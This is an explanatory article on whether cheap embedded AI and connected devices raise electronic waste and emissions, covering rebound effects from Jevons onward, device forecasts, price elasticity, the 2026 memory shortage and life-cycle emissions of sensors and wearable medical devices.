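# Does cheap embedded AI increase electronic waste and emissions? Rebound effects of connected devices

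## Embedded AI, electronic waste and the rebound argument

Embedded AI is machine learning that runs inside an everyday object, such as a lamp, a toy or a medical patch, rather than in a data centre. The chips that run it cost little and draw very little power, so manufacturers can add it to products that never contained computers. Engineers and environmental researchers disagree about how this will affect the environment. Some expect large numbers of short-lived gadgets that add to waste and factory emissions. Others expect the gadgets to save so much energy in buildings, farms and industry that their own footprint hardly matters. Much of the disagreement concerns the rebound effect, the tendency of people and markets to respond to a saving by using more.

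### Machine learning on a small chip

A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that contains a processor and memory and controls one product, such as a washing machine or a toaster. Tiny machine learning (TinyML) means running machine learning on such chips. *Is TinyML Sustainable?* (Prakash, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) puts its typical power draw at about one milliwatt, compared with roughly one watt for mobile hardware and one kilowatt for a cloud system. The founders of TinyML4D, a network of universities in developing countries, explain in The Conversation that engineers collect data and train a model in the cloud, then copy a compact version to the device, which can then work without an internet connection.

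A connected device is an object with electronics that exchanges data over a network, excluding phones, computers, tablets and televisions. Together these objects form the Internet of Things (IoT). Connected devices and embedded AI overlap only partly. A plain thermometer with a radio is a connected device without machine learning, and a TinyML device may store its results without sending them anywhere.

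Engineers want to run AI models on a sensor's own chip so that its radio transmits less. In the older design of a sensor that listens for one species of bird, the radio sends every recording to a server, which runs the model. In the TinyML design, the sensor's microcontroller runs a small neural network on each recording. If the network detects the bird, the radio sends a short alert. Otherwise, the radio stays off and the sensor sleeps until the next recording. In *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used at each step of both designs on a common microcontroller, for images as well as sounds. Processing on the chip cut the sensor's energy use by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.9, depending on how often it transmitted, with a loss of accuracy that they consider acceptable. Most of the saving comes from the radio, because sending long messages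 takes a lot of energy. Their figures cover only the energy used at the sensor, not the server's electricity or the manufacture of the sensor.

### Waste, emissions and the life of a device

E-waste is any discarded product with a plug or a battery. The bird sensor becomes e-waste when its owner throws it out, even if it still works.

Emissions are usually measured in CO2e. Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet, so analysts convert each one into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect and add them up. They do this within a life-cycle assessment, an account of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Prakash and colleagues divide a microcontroller's life into five stages: raw materials, manufacture, transport, use and end of life. Embodied emissions come from making a device and bringing it to its user, while operational emissions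 come from the electricity it uses.

An embedded AI device that draws one milliwatt around the clock uses just under nine watt-hours in a year, about what a ten-watt bulb uses in an hour. Making the device more efficient would therefore save very little energy. The waste and emissions from such devices depend mainly on how many factories make and what goes into each one.

### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that is lost because people or markets respond to it:

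R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If engineers expect a new heating control to save a household 100 kWh a year, but it saves only 70 kWh, then R = 1 − (70 ÷ 100) = 0.30, or 30%. The family may have kept the rooms warmer because heat had become cheaper. Both savings are differences from a baseline, the energy the household would have used without the control, which nobody can observe directly. A saving can also fall short because the engineers were too optimistic or the installer was careless. Such a shortfall is not a rebound, but it raises R just as a rebound would.

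At R = 100%, the whole saving disappears. Above 100%, total use rises after the efficiency gain, which economists call backfire. For example, a hypothetical farm has 100 sensors that each use one unit of energy. TinyML cuts this to a fifth of a unit, so the expected saving is 80 units. Because the batteries now last longer, the farmer finds it practical to run 1,000 sensors instead of 100. Total use rises from 100 units to 200, so the actual saving is −100 and R = 1 − (−100 ÷ 80) = 225%. R leaves out both the benefit the farmer presumably gets from the 900 additional sensors and the emissions from making them.

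Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), distinguishes rebounds by where they occur. A direct rebound is greater use of the service that became cheaper, such as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car drives further. An indirect rebound occurs in other goods and services. UKERC's summary of the review gives the example of a family that insulates its loft and puts the savings towards an overseas holiday. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of direct and indirect effects, including effects such as a fall in energy prices that encourages others to use more. Indirect effects can be much larger than direct ones. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, cites a model of Austrian households in which a 10% gain in the efficiency of fossil-fuel use led to an economy-wide rebound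 of 65%, with direct effects accounting for only 8 to 12 percentage points of that.

The usual size of the economy-wide rebound effect is unsettled. Sorrell concluded that it is at least 10% and may often exceed 50%, but that efficiency gains do not routinely raise total energy use. Santetti's estimates for the United States come close to 100% within about three years. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Santetti uses national statistics on energy use, energy prices and economic activity to estimate how energy use changes after an unexpected efficiency gain. These statistics do not record efficiency gains directly, so studies of this type infer them from falls in energy use that prices and economic activity do not explain. An unusually mild winter could also cause such a fall, and the later recovery in energy use would look like a rebound.

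### Jevons and the coal question

The idea goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently would increase its consumption. Many of his contemporaries, worried about Britain's coal supply, hoped that better engines and furnaces would do more work with less fuel. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. He reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each consumes. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same yield, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, demand grows, and eventually the increase in the number of furnaces outweighs the saving in each. Where this doesn't happen within one trade, he added, that trade's progress stimulates others that also burn coal.

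Jevons's best-known evidence came from Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. If coal use per ton fell to exactly a third, the modern formula gives a rebound of about 1,450%. That figure would be a credible measure of cause and effect only if the saving of coal had caused all the growth of the Scottish iron trade, which would surely have grown without cheaper smelting, though by less. A source that Jevons quotes attributes the growth only "in some part" to the more economical process.

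Jevons also made an exception, often omitted from later accounts, for coal burned in homes, which was about a third of the total. He thought that coal saved there would mostly remain in the ground for later generations. Sorrell similarly argues that backfire is more likely with technologies that spread through the whole economy, especially when producers adopt them at an early stage, as happened with steam engines and electric motors. It is less likely with technologies that only save energy, such as thermal insulation. Embedded AI is hard to place on this scale. Cheap machine learning on a chip resembles the electric motor because it has uses in almost any product, but a particular application, such as a control that turns off the heating in empty rooms, is closer to insulation.

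### From coal to connected devices

Applied to embedded AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning on small chips becomes cheaper, so manufacturers build it into more products and the number of devices grows.
2. Every additional device causes emissions in manufacture and becomes waste at the end of its life.
3. Some of these devices save energy or materials elsewhere, and people respond to those savings by using more.
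4. Therefore the net effect may be harmful, unless the savings that survive the response exceed the harm done by the devices.

The conclusion is conditional, and each step in the argument needs its own evidence. Low prices alone do not mean that the number of devices will grow. Prakash and colleagues point out that most ordinary microcontrollers can already run TinyML, so a washing machine that gains a model on its existing chip does not add a device. Rebound can also occur at two points. Cheaper computing may lead manufacturers to make more devices, and cheaper heating or lighting may lead the owners of those devices to use more of it. A low rebound in household heating or lighting therefore does not guarantee a low rebound in device production.

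Concern about waste came before the calculations. The journalist Stacey Higginbotham named the problem in *The Internet of Trash* (2018), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Higginbotham complained that manufacturers were putting semiconductors into products that previously had none, and that the added computing was shortening the lives of products, from perhaps 15 years to five. Neither effect is strictly a rebound, because neither begins with a saving, so waste can grow even if R is zero. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) calls such effects induction, where a technology stimulates the consumption of some other resource, and obsolescence, where it shortens another product's useful life.

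Some promoters of machine learning on small chips took the point seriously. In *Can we avoid the Internet of Trash?*, Warden (2019) expected smart sensors to multiply the number of chips in the world about tenfold, many of them in stick-on packages that would end up in building rubble and leaf litter. Warden proposed tags for finding sensors with dead batteries, and a ten-cent deposit to encourage people to look for them. Four years later, Warden co-authored *Is TinyML Sustainable?* (Prakash et al., 2023), which took up Higginbotham's phrase and compared the emissions of a hypothetical 250 billion TinyML devices with the emissions they might avoid. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the devices could avoid more emissions than they cause. They named the rebound effect as a limitation and tried to allow for it by assuming far more devices than exist. This assumption covers growth in the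 number of devices, but not what people do with the energy the devices save.

Research on AI more widely has the same gap. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) observes that the debate over AI's footprint has concentrated on direct impacts, such as data centres' use of energy and water. *Expert Assessment* (2025) ranks rebound among the best-supported of AI's systemic environmental risks, but a literature review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), describes environmental research on such systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual. These judgements can be reconciled because economists have measured rebound many times for cars and home heating, but very little of that work concerns AI.

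### Waste and emissions are separate questions

Higginbotham's question was about trash, but the 2023 answer was mainly in CO2e, and a good result for one does not imply a good result for the other. A tonne of CO2e that a household avoids by burning less gas offsets a tonne that a chip factory emits, because warming depends on total emissions. A heating control that saves gas for ten years may therefore avoid many times its embodied emissions, but its circuit board still has to be disposed of. For waste to fall, the devices would have to replace other electronics or make other equipment last longer, as a sensor might do by detecting a fault in a motor before the motor fails.

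A measure that lowers emissions can also add to waste directly. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the example of moving AI work to newer hardware, which saves energy and carbon but leaves the old hardware to be discarded (*Driving AI-IoT design towards the UN sustainable development goals (SDGs)*, 2022). The group considers it a mistake to assume that other environmental problems will resolve themselves once emissions fall. It also mentions smart clothing, whose embedded sensors are difficult and expensive to recycle. Prakash and colleagues concede of their own result that TinyML may reduce carbon emissions on balance and still not have a positive overall effect on other environmental measures.

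## Whether cheaper intelligence leads to more devices

The first step in the argument is that cheaper AI leads to more devices. The usual reason for expecting this is price.

### The price mechanism

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of −1.5, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1.5%. A large price cut works like many small ones in a row, so the increases compound. If the elasticity stays constant, the cut multiplies sales by

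p^ε

where p is the new price as a fraction of the old one and ε is the elasticity.

If the price of a smart lamp halves and the price elasticity of demand is −1.5, sales rise to 0.5^(−1.5) = 2.83 times their old level. If a simpler design also cuts each lamp's footprint by 40%, the footprint of all the lamps sold in a year becomes 0.6 × 2.83 = 1.70 times the old total. The total footprint therefore rises by 70% instead of falling by the 40% the designers expected, which is a rebound of about 275%.

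Let f be the new footprint of each device as a fraction of the old one. The total falls only if

f × p^ε < 1, or equivalently f < p^(−ε)

If the price halves and the elasticity is −1.5, the total shrinks only if f is below 0.5^1.5 = 0.35, which means each lamp's footprint must fall by more than about 65%. With the same halved price and the 40% cut, the total shrinks only if the elasticity is between 0 and about −0.74.

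If a device's price and footprint fall in the same proportion, the total footprint rises above its old level, an outcome called backfire, only if demand is elastic (a price elasticity more negative than −1). *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a paper on the energy use of large AI models, treats elastic demand as a condition for any direct rebound, which is too strict because a rebound can also occur without backfire. For example, if price and footprint both halve and the elasticity is only −0.5, the total footprint falls to 0.71 of its old level, so increased buying cancels about 41% of the expected saving.

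The elasticity of −1.5 is only an illustration, and halving the cost of the AI cuts the price of the lamp by less than half. Prakash and colleagues put the price of a TinyML system at about $10 and expect microcontrollers to cost less than $0.50 each. If the cost of a 50-cent chip falls to 25 cents, the price of a $10 device falls by 2.5%, and at the same elasticity its sales rise by about 4%. The effect is larger if the AI lets the manufacturer use a smaller battery or a cheaper radio. It could be much larger if the AI makes a new kind of product possible, but a new product has no earlier price or sales from which to calculate an elasticity.

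### Four routes from cheap AI to hardware

Cheaper AI can affect the amount of hardware by four routes, and only two of them add to it.

Manufacturers may put chips into objects that had none, such as lamps or disposable packaging, and each of these objects adds to the number of electronic devices. One example is electronic shelf labels, which replace printed price tags in shops. The research firm Transforma Insights (2026), in *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025*, expects inventory equipment, chiefly these labels, to be one of the two largest groups of connected devices by 2035. Shelf labels can work without machine learning, so chips would spread into new objects to some extent even if AI stayed expensive.

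Cheap AI may also lead people to replace working products sooner. Keeping 100 million thermostats in use takes 10 million new ones a year if each lasts ten years, but 20 million if owners replace them after five. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of Apple, which released a set of AI features that ran only on the most recent iPhones, so owners of older ones had to buy a new phone to get them. There should be less pressure to replace devices with TinyML, because many of its models run on standard microcontrollers. Prakash and colleagues see this as an opportunity to reuse old hardware.

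The third possibility is that the AI is only software, as with the washing machine whose existing chip gains a model. This could account for a lot of the growth in embedded AI. Prakash and colleagues cite an estimate of two billion TinyML installations in 2022 and a projection of 11 billion for 2027. They also count about 250 billion microcontrollers in use worldwide but only about 15 billion connected devices, so most microcontrollers are in products with no network connection. Manufacturers could add machine learning to many of these products without adding a chip, but only if the model fits into the product's existing memory. Adding memory raises both the cost and the emissions of producing each device, even if the number of devices stays the same.

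Finally, one device may replace several. A hypothetical camera that counts people, detects smoke and reads a meter could replace three sensors, if the owner doesn't install it alongside them. The saving also depends on what the device replaces. Luccioni and colleagues cite a comparison in which making one Kindle e-reader caused as much CO2 as 115 printed books. A reader who would otherwise have bought 200 books therefore causes lower emissions by buying the Kindle, but still has one more electronic device to discard.

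A count of "AI devices" mixes these routes together. The trade publication EMSNow reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint on cellular modules, which connect devices to mobile networks, in *AI-Embedded Cellular Module Adoption Loses Momentum in Q1 2026* (2026). Modules with some form of AI made up 6% of shipments in early 2026, and Counterpoint expects 25% by 2030. That share could rise even if the total number of modules shipped did not grow.

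### How many connected devices there are

The research firm IoT Analytics counted 16.6 billion connected devices at the end of 2023 (*State of IoT 2024*, 2024). IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports the firm's figures of 18.5 billion for the end of 2024 and an expected 21.1 billion for the end of 2025. IoT Analytics kept the latter figure in its 2026 review of the business market. Transforma Insights estimated 21 billion for the same date, with 5 billion units sold during 2025.

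Only projections are available for 2026. At the growth rates the two firms expect, roughly 9% and 13% a year, the total at the end of 2026 would be between 23 and 24 billion. Transforma Insights' forecast implies sales of about 5.4 billion units that year.

The two firms' figures agree closely partly by luck, since firms define a connected device differently. Transforma Insights includes connected televisions, which are left out of the counts used by Pirson and Bol (2021) in *Assessing the embodied carbon footprint of IoT edge devices*. *IoT forecast*, a report by Saunders and Kasujee (2026) for the consultancy Analysys Mason, forecasts only 8.4 billion connections by 2034, about two thirds of them in China. Transforma Insights puts China's share at 35% of all connections but 54% of cellular ones, which suggests that the Analysys Mason forecast mostly covers devices on mobile and similar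 long-range networks.

Yearly sales matter more for waste than the number of devices in use. Transforma Insights expects the number in use to grow by 27 billion in ten years, reaching 48 billion in 2035, and yearly sales to rise from 5 billion to 10.4 billion. If sales grow at a steady rate, they will total about 76 billion over those ten years. Since the number in use would grow by only 27 billion, about 49 billion devices would go out of use. On this forecast, a change in how long devices last could affect factory output more than a moderate change in how many devices people own.

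### The record of forecasts

Early forecasts of the number of devices were mostly far too high. *Internet of Things* (Hittinger and Jaramillo, 2019), an article in Science, cited a figure of up to 30 billion connected objects by 2020, but IoT Analytics' growth figures imply only about 14 billion at the end of 2022. Zona-M's blog post *IoT for Sustainable Energy?* (2019) quotes a forecast of over 75 billion by 2025, about three and a half times the eventual count. Pirson and Bol cite forecasts for 2030 that reach more than 200 billion, but IoT Analytics now expects 39 billion, and GSMA Intelligence, in *IoT market outlook to 2035*, expects 40.8 billion.

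A 2018 forecast by IoT Analytics was much more accurate. Its predicted total for 2025 was about 400 million, or 2%, above the firm's later figure. The firm compared the forecast with its own count, which avoided the differences in definition that make other forecasts hard to check.

Prakash and colleagues estimated when their scenario of 250 billion TinyML devices could occur by extending the existing growth in connected devices in two ways. Their linear projection adds just under two billion devices every year, while their exponential projection adds about 15%. The last column below uses the slower exponential rate implied by Transforma Insights' forecast, about 8.6% a year, starting from 21 billion devices at the end of 2025.

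| Connected devices | Linear growth | Exponential growth, about 15% a year | Exponential growth, about 8.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 2041 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 100 billion | 2067 | 2036 | 2044 |
| 250 billion | 2144 | 2043 | 2055 |
| 1 trillion | 2531 | 2053 | 2072 |

The linear and exponential projections by Prakash and colleagues start from the same data but reach 250 billion devices a century apart. Recent counts do not yet show which is closer. By IoT Analytics' figures, the number of devices rose by 1.9 billion in 2024, almost exactly the linear rate, and by 2.6 billion in 2025, closer to the exponential rate. Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely, and IoT Analytics expects growth to slow after 2030 as fewer unconnected objects worth connecting remain.

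The failed forecasts weaken any estimate of future emissions that takes the number of devices from a market forecast. They do not refute the price mechanism, because cheaper chips can raise sales even if forecasters misjudge by how much. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge a similar episode, citing Koomey and Masanet, who recall that alarming projections of computers' energy use during the dot-com boom never came true, partly because the data were poor and partly because data centres became much more efficient.

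### The case for expecting a rebound

Hittinger and Jaramillo accept that connected devices will probably reduce the energy needed for a fixed level of services, but they question whether that level will stay fixed. They looked at electronics in American homes between 1992 and 2007. The energy needed to make a laptop, spread over the years of its use, fell from 1,930 to 350 megajoules a year. Yet the energy needed to make all of an average household's electronics rose from 2,150 to 2,600 megajoules a year, because households owned more of them. The energy used to run the electronics roughly tripled, which they also attribute to more devices and heavier use.

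These figures show that the total footprint can grow while the footprint per device shrinks, but not that efficiency gains caused the growth. Between those years the internet reached most homes and laptops became far more useful, so households would have bought more electronics even if each device had still taken the same energy to make. Jevons's figures for Scottish iron have the same weakness.

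Pirson and Bol consider a rebound likely because several of the conditions under which rebound usually occurs hold for connected devices. The usual conditions include buyers with high incomes, products that save time or money, and policies that consider only energy efficiency. Pirson and Bol expect people to buy more devices if they keep getting cheaper, but add that rebound is very difficult to predict for a new technology.

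Luccioni and colleagues extend the argument to AI, describing the growing number of speakers, microwaves and refrigerators with AI features as an indirect rebound, in which progress in AI increases the consumption of other products. Their hardware figures, however, come from data centres. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* gives a similar example from Google, which reported that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini model fell 33-fold within a year. Google has also said that adding AI to more of its products may make its emissions harder to reduce. *Expert Assessment* concludes from such cases that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in expanding their markets.

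That generalisation is plausible for data centres but applies only partly to sensors. A company that runs large models can turn almost any gain in efficiency into bigger models or more requests, and computing is a large part of its costs. A household, however, has a limited number of rooms to heat, and the microcontroller is only a few percent of the price of a $10 device. The generalisation applies better to manufacturers than to households, because a manufacturer can keep looking for new products to put a cheap chip in.

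### Limits other than cost

The main reply is that cost is only one limit on demand, and making a microcontroller 25 cents cheaper does not remove the others. GSMA Intelligence, in *IoT*, describes businesses that want systems to work with their old equipment and scattered data, and whose goal is not to buy more devices. IoT Analytics lowered its forecast in 2024, citing cautious business spending, high interest rates, limited chip supply and armed conflict. A year later it cited postponed investment and weak demand in China.

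Labour costs can also matter more than hardware costs. Prakash and colleagues describe a forest-monitoring project in which a single trip to install sensors replaced regular fieldwork by 150 to 160 employees. With savings that large, the project would probably have gone ahead at almost any realistic chip price. But Prakash and colleagues also cite researchers who think farm robots will spread worldwide only if smaller farms can afford them.

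The strength of the reply depends on who buys the devices, and the research firms disagree about that. For 2035, GSMA Intelligence expects businesses to account for 69% of connections, while Transforma Insights expects consumer devices to make up 56% of the total. A factory manager has to pay for installation and integration whatever the sensor costs. Someone who buys a talking toy has neither expense, so a lower price is more likely to decide the purchase.

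AI could also increase demand without making devices cheaper. IoT Analytics expects AI to be a main driver of growth until 2030, because better AI makes the data from devices more valuable. For example, a farmer may want more soil sensors once a model can turn their readings into advice on watering. Sales would rise even if the price stayed the same, so price elasticity would not measure this increase. The model might run in a data centre, so cheap AI outside the device could also increase the number of devices.

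To separate these influences, researchers would need to observe a change in the cost of embedded AI that was unrelated to demand, then compare sales of products that depend on embedded AI with sales of similar products that do not. Hittinger and Jaramillo do not make this comparison, and they describe the existing data on behaviour and adoption as insufficient. Pirson and Bol do not estimate elasticity. The claim that cheaper AI increases device sales therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning and comparisons with other technologies.

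### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the cost of some electronics rose sharply because companies building AI data centres bought so many memory chips that the chips became scarce and expensive for everyone else. Buyers of phones and sensors did not cause the increase, so the shortage can be used to test how price affects sales. If cheaper electronics lead to more sales, more expensive electronics should lead to fewer.

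For phones, higher prices are accompanied by lower shipments, as expected. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites forecasts by the research firm IDC that the average smartphone price will rise by 28.7% in 2026 and shipments will fall by 14%. IDC expects prices to rise by a further 16.5% in 2027 and shipments to fall by a further 12.6%. The same pattern already appears in India, where shipments fell by 11.1% in the second quarter of 2026 while the total value of phones sold rose by 1.7%, which implies an average price increase of about 14% (IDC, *India’s Smartphone Shipments Fall 11.1% in Q2 2026*, 2026).

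IDC's worldwide forecast for 2026 implies a rough elasticity of about −0.6. With that value, halving the price in the lamp example would multiply sales by only 1.5, and the total footprint would fall by 9% instead of rising by 70%.

The calculation is unreliable for several reasons. Part of the rise in the average price comes from a change in which phones people buy. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and selling fewer cheap phones raises the average even if no individual phone costs more. The true price increase is then smaller than 28.7%, and buyers respond more strongly to each 1% increase than the calculation suggests. The shortage can bias the result in the opposite direction. If a manufacturer cannot get enough memory, some buyers who would pay the higher price cannot find a phone, and these lost sales look like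 a response to price. The timing of sales also shifts when buyers expect prices to change. Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), analysts at IDC, attribute Apple's record second-quarter shipments partly to customers who feared that prices would soon go up.

Even a reliable elasticity for phones would be of little use for predicting demand for cheap sensors. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) reports an estimate that memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026. A phone has several gigabytes of memory, whereas a TinyML device typically works with kilobytes, often on the microcontroller itself, so the memory shortage hardly affects its price. Most phone buyers can also keep the phone they already own for another year. A manufacturer deciding whether to put a 50-cent chip into a lamp has no equivalent option, and the lamp's buyer may never think about the chip.

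Cellular modules are a closer comparison, because they go into connected devices and some of them run AI. Their makers also faced higher prices more than a lack of supply, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Cellular IoT module shipments see solid growth*, so falling sales are less likely to reflect shortages. Shipments of modules with AI grew by 19% in 2025. EMSNow reports from Counterpoint's data that in the first quarter of 2026 they were 17% lower than a year earlier, their first decline after twelve quarters of growth. Counterpoint attributes the drop mainly to the price of memory, which these modules need more of to run AI models. The breakdown by module type supports this explanation. Shipments of modules that run applications with AI fell by 22% for those with only general-purpose processors and by 11% for those with dedicated AI hardware. Shipments of modules that use AI only to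 manage their network connection, which takes no additional memory, grew by 8%.

IoT Analytics reports in *IoT gateways market* that total shipments of cellular modules grew by 15% in the first half of 2026, although average prices rose. So when embedded AI became more expensive, customers bought fewer modules with AI but more modules overall. If the reverse also holds, cheaper AI would mainly add AI to devices that people were going to buy anyway, and would change the number of devices much less.

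That inference is tentative. The decline Counterpoint reported covers a single quarter, and some customers only postponed their projects. The modules that grew also serve different markets from those that shrank, since demand for internet routers accounted for all the growth in modules with AI for network management. The AI modules that lost sales contain processors far larger than a microcontroller. The shortage also made existing products more expensive, so its effects do not show which new products a very cheap chip would make possible.

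## Emissions from making and running connected devices

Emissions depend on which devices are sold as well as how many, because making a complex device can cause more than a hundred times the emissions of making a simple one. Power draw varies even more, from about a milliwatt for a typical TinyML sensor to more than a watt for a smart speaker.

### A sensor, part by part

Pirson and Bol estimated the embodied emissions of connected devices by dividing a device into blocks, such as processing, memory, casing and power supply, and defining up to four levels of hardware for each. For every level, they estimated the amount of material or silicon and multiplied it by the emissions per unit in a life-cycle database. A device's footprint is the sum of the emissions from its blocks, including transport from a factory in China to a user in Europe. It excludes emissions from the electricity the device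 uses and from its disposal.

To find out what real products contain, researchers took apart a Philips Hue occupancy sensor, which detects whether someone is in a room, and a Google Home Mini, a small voice assistant. Their method calculates a chip's emissions from its area, so they dissolved the assistant's chip packages in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside.

The occupancy sensor came to about 1.4 kg CO2e. The combination of their typical values below adds up to that total.

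| Part | Typical contents | kg CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | About 6,800 km by plane, 300 km by truck | 0.40 | 29% |
| Casing | 50 g of plastic, 20 g of metal | 0.27 | 20% |
| Batteries | Two AAA cells | 0.18 | 13% |
| Microcontroller | 10 mm² of silicon, including radio and memory | 0.17 | 12% |
| Circuit board | 10 cm², four layers | 0.16 | 12% |
| Small components | Capacitors, resistors and similar parts | 0.11 | 8% |
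| Button and lights | One button, two LEDs | 0.06 | 4% |
| Sensor | One simple sensor | 0.02 | 1% |

The microcontroller accounts for only about an eighth of the sensor's footprint, and flying the sensor to Europe emits more than twice as much as making the microcontroller. A machine-learning model that fits on the existing chip adds nothing to manufacturing emissions. If the model needs a 17 mm² chip instead of a 10 mm² one, the top of Pirson and Bol's range for microcontrollers, the sensor's footprint rises by 0.12 kg, or 9%.

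A model too large for any microcontroller adds much more to a device's footprint. If the manufacturer switches to the smallest application processor listed, the type of chip that runs a full operating system, and adds 128 megabytes each of working memory and storage, the footprint rises to about 2.4 kg. With a mid-sized processor, a gigabyte of working memory and four of storage, it reaches about 5 kg, and the processor and memory account for three quarters of that. *CO2-Meter* (2025), a paper on running language models outside data centres, notes that earlier studies traced the emissions of simple connected devices to casings, boards and batteries, but that those devices lack the larger chips language models need.

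### How much devices differ

Pirson and Bol estimate emissions of 7.3 kg for the voice assistant, 10.4 kg for a smart watch, and 14.1 kg for a small drone. They based the watch estimate on published teardowns of Apple and Garmin models. The uncertainty is large even for a single product, with a range of 5.4 to 19.5 kg for the watch. Adding up the lowest value for every block gives 0.3 kg, and adding up the highest gives 47.4 kg, which is 158 times as much. Emissions for smartphones usually differ by less than a factor of ten.

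Chips account for a larger share of a device's footprint as devices become more complex. Chen, Attari and colleagues (2024), whose *IoTCO2* tool estimates the footprint of machine learning on connected devices, cite a share of 30 to 60% for parts that do no computing, which leaves 40 to 70% for processors and memory. Zhang, Bainbridge and colleagues (2024), in *Life cycle assessment (LCA) of circular consumer electronics based on IC recycling*, compared a smart watch with a television remote control. Chips dominated the watch's impact, so the best way to reduce it was to make the watch last longer and its chips easier to recycle. The best approach for the remote control was different.

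Chips can cause most of the warming impact even in a fairly simple device. *Hybrid Agricultural Monitoring System with Detachable, Biodegradable, and Printed pH Sensors* reports that chips cause 57% of the warming impact of a wireless soil sensor for farms, and the circuit board 18%. Such figures cover every chip in the device, including those that run the radio or manage the power, and a sensor without machine learning would need most of these too. AI is therefore seldom the main source of emissions in a device built around a microcontroller, even when the chips as a group are.

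### Why bottom-up estimates run low

A bottom-up estimate includes only the parts and processes that the analyst lists, and the emissions it misses are called truncation error. Pirson and Bol left out connectors, chargers, packaging and final assembly. They could not identify some of the chips, and real deliveries probably involve more stops than they assumed. The database they used may also make their estimate too low, because its values for chips are lower than those in other studies.

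Pirson and Bol compared their results with the footprints that Apple and Google publish for similar products. The companies' figures were up to three times as high for production and up to twice as high for transport. In an earlier study they cite, Apple's figures for laptops, tablets and music players were 1.3 to 2.7 times as high as bottom-up estimates. Pirson and Bol therefore suggest roughly doubling their results, which would put the occupancy sensor at about 3 kg and the watch at about 21 kg.

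Figures for a more recent product support a correction of that size. *Power Optimization for Sustainable Smart Speakers*, by Tripati, Nandy and other engineers at Amazon, reports lifetime emissions of 42 kg for an Echo Pop speaker, including 24 kg from electricity. The remaining 18 kg is about two and a half times Pirson and Bol's estimate for the Google Home Mini, although the speakers differ.

There is also evidence that doubling is too much. Ericsson's *Embodied carbon emissions of ICT devices assessed by different approaches* (2025) estimates the emissions from making phones, computers and home internet equipment in 2020 in several ways. Multiplying published product footprints by sales gave a total 35% higher than adding up emissions data from companies in the supply chain, the method the researchers trust most for totals. Pirson and Bol's correction raises their results to the level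 of such published footprints. If those are also 35% too high for connected devices, the right correction is about 1.5 instead of two.

### Wearable medical devices

The most detailed recent study is of wearable health devices that people often throw away within weeks. *Quantifying the global eco-footprint of wearable healthcare electronics* (Yang et al., 2025, Nature) covers glucose monitors, heart monitors, blood-pressure monitors and ultrasound imagers, from raw materials to disposal. Each device causes emissions of between 1.1 and 6.1 kg CO2e.

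Circuit boards and the chips on them account for roughly 70% of the emissions, according to PEESE's *Nature Paper on Wearable Health Electronics*, a summary by the study's co-authors at Cornell University. For the glucose monitor, heise online's *Study illuminates the ecological footprint of health electronics* puts the share at 96%, with 63% from chips alone. Gold is part of the reason, since mining a kilogram of it causes about 49,000 kg CO2e, more than a hundred times as much as mining the same amount of copper or aluminium.

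Replacing ordinary plastics with biodegradable ones therefore lowers the footprint by only 2 to 8%. Making the devices entirely with renewable energy would save 15%, according to the University of Chicago, where the study's lead author works. Replacing gold with other metals saves up to 30%. These metals corrode more easily, but that hardly matters in a sealed device that lasts a few weeks.

Reusing the electronics would cut emissions the most. A glucose monitor's enzyme sensor becomes inaccurate after about two weeks, and the user throws away the whole device, including electronics that still work. One user needs about 26 monitors a year. Even at 1.1 kg of emissions each, the bottom of the study's range, that is 29 kg a year, nearly three times Pirson and Bol's estimate for a smart watch that may last for years. Replacing only the sensor and battery would cut emissions per two-week cycle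 by more than 60%.

These results differ from those for the occupancy sensor, whose casing was the second-largest source of emissions, probably because a patch has a thin cover instead of a 70-gram case. The main source of emissions also varies between patches. All About Industries' *Alternative Materials Reduce the CO₂ Footprint by Up to 95 Percent* describes a glucose patch in which researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IZM traced almost the entire impact to the electrodes. Its developer switched to an optical sensor and cut the patch's carbon footprint by about 65%. Relying on the average result from the Nature study would have led a designer to start with the circuit board instead.

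### Electricity and batteries

A device that draws one watt continuously uses 8.76 kWh a year. Chen and colleagues give the emissions from electricity in Britain as 0.281 kg per kilowatt-hour, so running the device there for five years causes about 12 kg of emissions. A device that draws one milliwatt causes about 12 grams over the same period, less than 1% of the emissions from making the occupancy sensor. The sensor would have to draw more than 100 milliwatts for five years of use to cause as many emissions as its manufacture.

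Battery devices must draw very little power, so manufacturing them usually causes most of their emissions. *The environmental impact of telemonitoring vs. on-site cardiac follow-up* assesses a programme in which heart patients measured themselves at home with a smart watch, a scale and other devices. Making the devices caused 89% of the programme's warming impact.

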